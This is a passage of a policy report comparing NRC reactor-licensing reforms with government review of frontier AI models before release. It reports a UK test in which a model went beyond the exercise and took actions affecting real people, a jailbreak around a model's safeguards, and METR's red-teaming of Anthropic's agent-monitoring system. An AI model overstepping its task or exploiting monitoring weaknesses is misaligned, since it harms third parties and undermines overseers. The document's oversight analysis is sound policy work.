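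The order directed the NRC to create an expedited path for such designs, and to examine only the new risks of commercial use without revisiting risks the departments had already addressed. In July 2025, E&E News cited people with knowledge of a meeting at which a representative of the administration's Department of Government Efficiency reportedly told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" these reactors.

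The rule that the NRC finalized on October 22, 2026 demands more than a rubber stamp. A designer with new safety features previously had to prove them either through analysis, tests and experience or with a prototype. The NRC now also lets it cite information from an Energy or War Department authorization. The applicant must:

- show which parts of the earlier authorization satisfy which NRC requirements;
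- identify any differences in the design, its functions, its site, its hazards or the assumptions behind its safety case, and show that the commercial plant still meets the rules;
- meet every other legal and regulatory requirement that applies.

Suppose a company runs a 10-megawatt reactor in the Idaho desert for six months and then wants to build a 50-megawatt version beside a chemical plant on the Gulf Coast. The test could provide good evidence of how the fuel and control system behave at the temperatures it reached. The company would still have to analyze the effects of higher power, hurricanes, an accident at the chemical plant, and forty years of wear. It would also have to check that changing one system had not affected another.

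The final rule is worded more carefully than the NRC's April 2026 proposal. The proposal made a prior authorization with successful testing a third option beside the two existing kinds of proof. The final rule treats the earlier authorization as a source of evidence for meeting the existing requirement. The NRC received 136 comments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a repost of the agency's announcement. One came from Beyond Nuclear (2026) and 12 other environmental and antinuclear groups. In response, the NRC clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting all requirements.

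The NRC expects to avoid repeating reviews the departments have already done, but it could not estimate the savings. In November it issued guidance that matches its requirements to the departments' work in selected areas. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary and does not cover every requirement.

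This route is another form of early government contact, and NRC staff can take part before a company applies to them. Guidance that the agency released in January allows its staff to observe the departments' safety reviews, ask questions and give their views (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). They may also learn more from a running reactor than from white papers, since they can see whether the equipment works and whether the designer's predictions were right.

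But the Energy Department, not the NRC, decides whether the demonstration goes ahead, and it also wants the reactor to succeed. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict until Congress split it up. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten the safety directives for its reactor program, cutting hundreds of pages, and had shared the new versions with companies but not the public. Test data can still be good under weaker standards, because the standards don't change a temperature reading, but they do affect whether the department judges that temperature acceptable. The NRC should therefore give the department's measurements and its safety judgments different weight.

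### The July 2026 proposal

On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed to rewrite large parts of its older licensing rules and adjust Part 53. The proposal is about 550 pages long and has 17 main provisions. The NRC estimates that it would save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News. The proposal would loosen the tiers of certified designs and change design review in several other ways.

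The NRC would define "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" in its main reactor rules and use data-based thresholds to focus on credible risks. NuScale complained that reviewers had spent too long on extremely improbable events, and the new definitions could prevent some disputes like that. A new kind of reactor, though, may have little data to show that an event is improbable.

Designers could propose their own criteria in place of many numerical limits on temperature, pressure or dose, and could justify a departure from the general design criteria in the application itself. NuScale's first certification needed 17 exemptions, and a similar applicant might need far fewer. The staff would still have to judge the engineering, but each departure would not need a separate legal step.

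**Computer models.** The owner of a licensed plant could change some of its safety calculations without prior approval if it used an approved program for testing its models and estimating their uncertainty. The NRC would then judge how the company checks its models instead of judging each model. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency expects this to be particularly useful for new designs. This approach has the same weakness as the design acceptance criteria for the ABWR's software, since a sound process can still produce a bad result.

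**Preliminary designs.** The NRC has barely changed its list of what goes into a construction permit application since 1968. It now proposes to ask only for the detail it needs to make its findings, and to remove much of the language about water-cooled reactors. This should help developers like Kairos. It would also make topical reports more important, since the rest of the application may contain less.

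**Factory-built reactors.** A manufacturing license covers a final reactor design and the process for making many copies of it. The NRC has never issued one under Part 52. The agency would extend the license's maximum term from 15 to 40 years and let manufacturers submit their operating programs for early approval, so a company could reuse them at each site.

**Work before a permit.** Once the NRC docketed an application, the company could start building certain parts under a general license. The agency would focus its control on structures that could affect safety. At Vogtle, early site work went ahead while the NRC was still reviewing the shield building, and more work of this kind would make any late design change more expensive.

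The public could comment until August 31. The NRC had not issued a final version by early December, so it missed the order's November deadline for this part of the revision.

### Less outside review

The NRC has already changed two checks that come from outside the licensing staff. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May, covers the hearing that the law requires before every construction permit, even when nobody objects. It removes a list of environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make and lets the agency hold the hearing earlier, so that a finished application does not have to wait for it. Hearings that opponents request are separate. The NRC did not seek public comment first, on the ground that the change concerned only procedure.

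In November the NRC announced a direct final rule limiting the ACRS to safety-significant issues, including those that involve "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). There is a good case for exempting copies of approved reactors from another full review. But asking the committee only about issues that someone has already recognized as important is risky, because it could have kept NuScale's boron problem out of the committee's review.

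### The case for the changes

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the old rules were written when engineers knew less about reactors and had much weaker tools for analyzing them. He told Nuclear News that he saw Part 53 as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks" rather than rushing. He also considers exemptions a poor way to license new technology because applicants cannot predict how the staff will handle them.

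The history of NuScale and the early gas and sodium reactors supports him here. Applying a rule written for large plants with pumps to a plant without them can take months of work and may not make the plant any safer.

*New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, points out that only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years under the previous process. Both were at Vogtle, where licensing was probably only a secondary cause of delay. Utilities also ordered very few reactors in that period. Faster approval could therefore help individual developers without producing many more plants.

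### The case against them

One of the most detailed criticisms is *Fission for Algorithms*, by the safety specialists Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published it in November 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments and companies are using a supposed AI race to justify weaker nuclear regulation. They object to the short deadlines, the pressure to loosen radiation standards and the reliance on reactors tested by other departments.

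AI is part of the motive for the change, and Trump's order names it among the industries that nuclear plants could power. But AI cannot explain the whole change, because Congress asked for Part 53 in 2019, before the boom in AI data centers, and the ADVANCE Act had support from both parties.

Since their report, the NRC has proposed, on the same day as its licensing proposal, to drop the rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. Power Magazine reports that officials called the rule subjective and said they would keep the existing dose limits. Plants could then do less to reduce doses that are already legal. Whether that harms anyone depends on the effects of very small doses, which are hard to measure.

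The more serious criticism is that the NRC has lost its independence. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) says Trump's orders prompted this criticism. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether it is true.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The 1974 law that created the NRC allows the president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House said that the president can remove officials who exercise executive power, and that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. The dismissal gives the remaining commissioners a reason to fear for their jobs if they delay a favored project, though it does not show that any safety decision was wrong.

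The White House also reviews significant NRC rules before publication. In February 2025 Trump extended this review to independent agencies, which had been exempt. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which runs the review, classed the demonstration-reactor proposal as significant and the hearing rule as not significant. The NRC submitted the demonstration-reactor proposal for review. Supporters can answer that most federal agencies have worked this way for decades and that the office does not review individual licenses. But control over the rules matters because they determine what the staff can demand in every later license.

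The effect of staff losses is harder to judge. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that almost 200 people had left since January and that temporary appointees held nearly half of the senior posts. The agency already had too few specialists in advanced reactors. It still finished the TerraPower and X-energy reviews quickly, which supporters can cite as evidence that it has enough people. But no one can tell from the number of departures or the speed of a review whether the remaining staff missed something. The loss of experienced reviewers would probably matter most for unfamiliar designs.

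### What would settle the dispute

Reformers would consider their case proven if the NRC met its deadlines, companies paid less, and the resulting plants passed their inspections and had no more safety problems than older ones. Critics would look for cases where managers or political appointees overruled a technical objection, or where a problem that an earlier review would have caught appeared after construction.

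A few years without an accident would prove little. If 100 reactors each met the NRC's goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, the country could expect about one such accident a century. If weaker rules made accidents ten times as likely, the chance of seeing none in the next five years would still be about 60%.

Better evidence could come from the agency's files. Outsiders could compare draft rules before and after White House review, since the 1993 order governing that review requires agencies to identify the changes the White House requested. They could also count formal staff dissents and examine how managers answered them, as is already possible from the public record on NuScale's boron problem. The first operating license reviews for Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy will be a harder test, because the staff may have to tell a company with a nearly finished reactor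 that part of it is not good enough.

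## What governments see of frontier AI models before release, 2023 to 2026

Officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union learn about frontier AI models from notices, company reports and test access, mostly after training has finished. None of the three licenses models the way the NRC licenses reactors. In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a release, although Congress has never passed a law on when the government may do so.

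### The reporting duty of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Microsoft proposed licensing for highly capable models the same month. In July CNAS (2023), a security think tank, also built its policy proposals around frontier models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body, but Congress passed no licensing law.

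President Biden took a smaller step when he signed the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on October 30. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company that was training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or planned to, had to report to the Commerce Department. A hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that threshold.

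The company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Because the duty covered planned training, it began earlier than anything the United States has required since. But the order only entitled the department to information and gave it no power to stop a training run or require changes to one. The order also covered few models at first. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was at about a fifth of the threshold, according to outside estimates.

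In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports on training planned for the next six months. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, sent suggestions on security and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts, and the reporting duty ended with it.

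### What developers disclose now

The table puts the 2023 duty and its successors in order of the earliest stage at which a government can learn about a model.

| Arrangement | Earliest stage | What the developer discloses | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Planning | Current and planned training, security measures and safety test results | Yes, while it lasted |
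| EU AI Act | Planning or pre-training | A notice that the model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold. Companies that signed a code of practice also send a safety framework and a report on the model. | The notice is compulsory. The code is voluntary. |
| US framework of June 2026 | Development, if the developer asks whether its model is covered. Test access comes up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model. | Access to the model | No, on paper |
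| California's SB 53 | Internal use | Summaries of the risks from internal use, a public safety framework, a report at release and notice of serious incidents | Yes |
| US and UK testing agreements | Usually the last weeks before release | Access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards off | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly release | A public safety framework and notice of serious incidents | Yes, from January 2027 |

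**Testing agreements.** Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Other developers have since joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Neither institute can compel access to a model or block its release.

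The institutes test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its refusals. Government testers can also get a version that is never released to the public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British test of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

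AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the model's internet access on, as was standard in its tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. It published its findings on August 4, 2026, when customers already had access to the model. The test produced evidence that might not have appeared in a company's own report, but it also caused some of the harm that early testing is supposed to prevent.

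**The EU AI Act.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. The example cluster would cross the European threshold in about two weeks. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they will usually know before training starts. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines therefore tell them to estimate the total number of operations before a large pre-training run.

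The same guidelines encourage developers to cooperate informally with the Commission during training. Of these arrangements, this is the closest to the NRC's pre-application engagement, but the guidelines do not list topics to discuss or specify what kind of answer a developer would get. The compulsory notice mainly shows that the model meets the threshold, and need not include a prediction of the model's capabilities.

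Companies that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice have also promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including with lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a given amount of training. They promised to give the Commission their full safety framework and, normally, a report on each model by the model's release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

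A notice does not give officials access to the model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement on access to it only on June 1. The Commission could not enforce these parts of the Act, including by demanding access, until August, so before then it needed Anthropic's consent.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

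The law also requires large developers to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries can cover models that are never released to the public. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the office gets no access to the model.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies its main duties to developers above the same revenue level, and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to get permission to train or release a model.

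According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law into federal law and then stop states from adding their own rules. It also wants a stronger CAISI, which would test finished models and measure how much AI systems are speeding up their own improvement.

### The June 2026 order

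Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the administration reconsidered its opposition to government review. On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed officials to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers can ask about a model still under development, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

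Under the voluntary part of the order, a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's summary, says that this period comes before release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may therefore have to wait longer than the 30 days that press reports often describe. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

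Trump's order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* accepted this and concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that the classified test was what a compulsory system would need, since it could show when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

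The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* adds that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft, and that the framework leaves out models that anyone can download and modify. That is a large gap in a policy about hacking, because a developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it.

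### How the government withdrew two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting Mythos 5 and the company's new general release, Fable 5, under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone.

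Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon, and describes the jailbreak as giving access to Mythos 5.

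The two accounts also differ on how serious the problem was. RANE describes a threat to national security. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's description.

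US officials had seen Fable before its release. Anthropic said that the government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, though Anthropic warned at launch that narrower ones would exist. This testing gave the company no protection, because a testing agreement neither defines a sufficient level of safety nor commits the government to accept a result. Under the NRC's finality rules, by contrast, the agency needs stated grounds to reopen a question it has settled.

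Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law, but that this directive did not follow such a process. It argued that applying the directive's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company returned both models to service on July 1.

### Why critics call it licensing

Next, on June 26, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the general public, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the partners and that OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the models became public the next day. The delay lasted less than two weeks, but OpenAI had waited for official approval under a program that was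 supposed to be voluntary and did not yet have finished rules.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October by the legal publication Lawfare. He asks which models it covers, who may read the framework, and whether a developer may still share a model with foreign governments. He argues the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which the Center published in August.

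Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, which are the main things a licensing agency decides. Developers have also seen from what happened to Anthropic that the Commerce Department can take a company's best product off the market, which gives them a strong reason to agree to a request even if the law lets them refuse.

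Several commentators had reached the same view by the end of June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had really made approval compulsory from the start. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* questioned whether the model had frightened officials and suggested that they were punishing Anthropic, which had already fought the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

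The legal basis for requiring permits is uncertain. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require them without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The Commerce Department avoided that problem with Anthropic by using export controls, which rest on a separate law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described this as the first known American use of export controls in this way. OpenAI complied voluntarily at the government's request.

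"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June. It is harder to tell whether it describes the rest of the year, because two cases in two weeks are too few to prove that a permanent system exists, and the framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from counting later delays. The system also lacks much of what makes licensing tolerable for a developer. The NRC published its reasons for turning Oklo down and left the company free to apply again, whereas Anthropic got a letter without specifics.

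The secrecy also creates a risk of favoritism. Conner points out that a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without anyone learning why. The James Madison Institute fears that officials could trade approval for control over what a model tells its users. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing the level of computing power or capability that triggers a review. Developers would then at least know whether the rules applied to them.

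### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The federal framework focuses on models that companies are about to release. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, calls undisclosed models a loophole, because the best models at any time are usually known only to their developers. Most public evidence about undisclosed models comes from the companies and from outside reviewers they have given access.

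METR has done several such reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and judged the published argument inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text in response.

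Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers released and unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before staff start using a new model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic did not plan to release. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low for catastrophic harm caused by misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

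The same report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A normal pre-release test would probably have missed the failure, because the filters were working on the public product.

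METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples that the company had left out of its public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

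METR had much better access for the second review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

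The reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. Much of the estimate rests on an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

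Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when removed evidence mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. More access had let the reviewers answer a harder question, but it also meant that more of their evidence was a trade secret.

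METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's work, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a best estimate just below two and said that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

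## Could staged design review work during AI training?

METR reviewed Anthropic's models after the company had trained them. Under a system modeled on the NRC's pre-application program, reviewers would start months earlier. They would agree on the most important tests before training, follow the results during training, and check the developer's safeguards before its staff started using the model. Parts of this could work well for AI, but no regulator could approve a model in advance as the NRC approves a reactor design, and developers would need a reason to take part.

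### Who has proposed it

Almost nobody has proposed copying the NRC's pre-application program. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four categories: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between states, international agreements, and domestic safety rules. Works in the last category, which is the newest, treat the NRC as an example of a strong expert agency that oversees a technology throughout its life, but Hatz mentions none that recommend the NRC's early talks with designers.

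Several writers have proposed similar steps under other names. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is the closest match, and it is based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would first talk informally with a new federal regulator. To get permission to train, it would then have to forecast the model's abilities at several points in the training run. During the run, the developer and regulator would agree on the requirements for release and on tests of whether the model met them.

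In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests first requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs. Later, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. Eventually, they might need a regulator's approval for each run, as is already the case for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

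Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the NRC as a model for preventing accidents and for requiring separate permissions to build and to operate. But their model for contact at every stage of development is the Food and Drug Administration.

The European Commission (2025) has come closest to staged design review in practice by inviting informal cooperation during training. It promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" to enforcing the AI Act.

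### The case for starting before training

Some decisions are much easier to change before training than afterwards. A developer can take papers on making viruses more contagious out of the training data before the model learns from them, but removing that knowledge later may require retraining the model. The developer also has to choose a data center, reserve chips for safety tests, and decide which intermediate copies of the model to keep. Security decisions are the most urgent, because no later fix can undo the theft of a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gives the risk of theft before release as a reason to regulate development as well as release.

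Agreeing on a test beforehand also makes its results more believable. Once a model is finished, the developer wants to release it and has a reason to choose a test the model will pass or to dismiss a bad score. Both are much harder if the developer has already committed to the test, the number of attempts and its response to each possible score.

Early contact would also let the regulator learn about the technology before having to make a difficult decision. For the same reason, the NRC lets its staff observe other departments' reactor reviews. An AI regulator could observe tests by CAISI, AISI or METR.

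The caseload looks manageable. Belfield expects governments to deal with five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year, for a total of at most 20. The NRC has held early talks with a similar number of reactor developers at once.

The reactor cases only partly support these arguments. NRC staff found a weakness in PRISM when the reactor was still only a design, but more than eight years of talks with NuScale did not reveal the boron problem.

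### An invented example: testing a model's hacking ability

This example and its numbers are fictional. A developer plans to start a 100-day pre-training run in September. The regulator has a capable technical staff but, like the NRC in pre-application talks, cannot order the developer to stop.

In March, the AI developer prepares an engagement plan that covers the size of the run, the data, the security of the data center, the abilities it expects the model to have, and the date when its staff will start using the model for real work. Thorium Atomics, a Canadian company, is preparing an engagement plan for its Tesseract reactor, and the NRC has assigned a project number and a project manager, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

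From April to August, the review covers the test. The developer submits the equivalent of a topical report on one question: how to measure whether the model can break into a company's network by itself. The developer proposes giving the model 20 attempts, with a day for each, to reach a protected file on a simulated network. If the model succeeds in more than 30% of them, the developer will isolate it from the internet and from the developer's own systems.

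The reviewers find three problems:

- **Too few attempts.** If the model succeeded in seven of 20 attempts, or 35%, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. With 105 successes in 300 attempts, also 35%, the range would narrow to about 30% to 41%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so the simulated networks also have to differ from one another.
- **Refusals.** A model that refuses to hack might score badly despite having the ability. The developer therefore has to test a version without this training.
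- **No check on the test itself.** The developer has to run the test on an existing model that is known to be good at hacking. If that model scores badly, something is wrong with the test.

The developer revises its report, and the regulator approves the method for one year and for networks up to a stated size. The regulator can reopen the approval if models learn to recognize the simulation.

**September to December: results during training.** The developer has forecast a success rate at three set points and runs the test at each.

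| Share of planned computing used | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2–6% | 4% |
| 50% | 5–15% | 13% |
| 75% | 10–25% | 34% |

The last result is clearly outside the forecast, because with 300 attempts the plausible range is about 29% to 40%. With the original 20 attempts, the developer could have dismissed seven successes as bad luck, because they would still have been consistent with the forecast. The regulator asks for a new forecast and tighter control over who can open the saved copies. Under Salvador's proposal, it could also pause training in an extreme case.

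The readiness check takes place in January. After post-training, the model succeeds in 52% of attempts. The developer wants 2,000 engineers to use it for programming, with the promised isolation and a log of every action. Reviewers visit and find that the log misses one of the engineers' tools. The developer fixes the log before anyone starts work.

At each point, the regulator can reach only a limited conclusion.

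| Point | The regulator could conclude | It could not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement plan | Which specialists it needs, and which dangerous abilities have no adequate test | Anything about the model's safety |
| Approval of the test | A score will be good evidence of hacking ability within the stated limits | What the model will score |
| Results during training | The forecast is holding or has failed, and the planned safeguards may be too weak | How capable the finished model will be after post-training |
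| Readiness check | The promised safeguards are in place for this use by these people | The model is safe to release, or has no dangerous abilities that nobody tested |

### A model's abilities are partly discovered

A reactor's designers decide how many valves it has, but an AI developer chooses the data and computing power and then has to find out what the model can do. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that regulators cannot directly analyze or specify such a system because its behavior emerges from training. They still propose adapting the expert-agency approach used to oversee aviation and nuclear power.

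The NRC offers a shorter review only if the design changes little after the early talks. An AI developer could not promise that a model's abilities would change little, but it could keep the test, the limits and the planned uses fixed. The NRC also focuses on methods when it reviews an unfinished reactor. Reactors can surprise their designers too, as NuScale's did.

This reply works only for abilities that someone thought to test. NuScale's reviewers could draw on decades of experiments with water and fuel when they looked for accidents missing from the safety analysis, but AI reviewers have much less evidence to use. They would need to spend part of their time looking for unexpected abilities, using tests that the developer had not seen.

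A model can also become more capable after training. Salvador gives the example of "chain of thought" prompting, in which a user gets a model to reason step by step. This technique improved the performance of existing models as soon as researchers discovered it. A regulator should therefore state which tools and ways of using the model its conclusions cover, and review the model again when those change.

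The NRC requires a company that wants to rely on earlier fuel tests to justify applying them to its new fuel. An AI regulator should likewise require a developer that bases its forecast on small models or the previous generation to justify applying those results to the new model.

### A model can do harm before release

An unfueled reactor poses no nuclear hazard, so the NRC can make its final checks just before fuel loading. The hazards of an AI model have no equally clear starting point. Someone can steal a saved copy during training, and the company's own staff may use the model long before the public does. A review just before release would come too late to address either risk.

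Moving the reviews earlier deals with part of this problem. Salvador would have the regulator check security before training, and the illustration adds a check before internal use. But that check depends on knowing when internal use begins, which is harder to observe than fuel loading because one engineer can start it by typing a command. Developers also use unfinished models to run experiments, write training examples and grade other models' answers. A workable rule might cover any use in which the company relies on the model's output for something other than testing the model.

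A company could still cheat. Salvador lists unauthorized internal use among the main enforcement problems and recommends whistleblower protection and better ways to track computing power. The NRC's pre-application program is little help here because the agency mostly sees what the developer chooses to share.

### Developers talk to the NRC because they need a license

A reactor company pays for early advice because it cannot build or operate without the NRC's permission, but an AI developer can usually train and use a model without anyone's permission. A developer that expects an unfavorable review has good reason not to request one, so reviewers in a purely voluntary program would probably learn least about the riskiest projects.

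Governments could create other incentives. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. In the European Union, developers already have a reason to talk to the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand information, test models, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the computing threshold. The Commission then decides, according to the law firm Steptoe. A developer could get that decision before training ends, but it determines only which duties apply.

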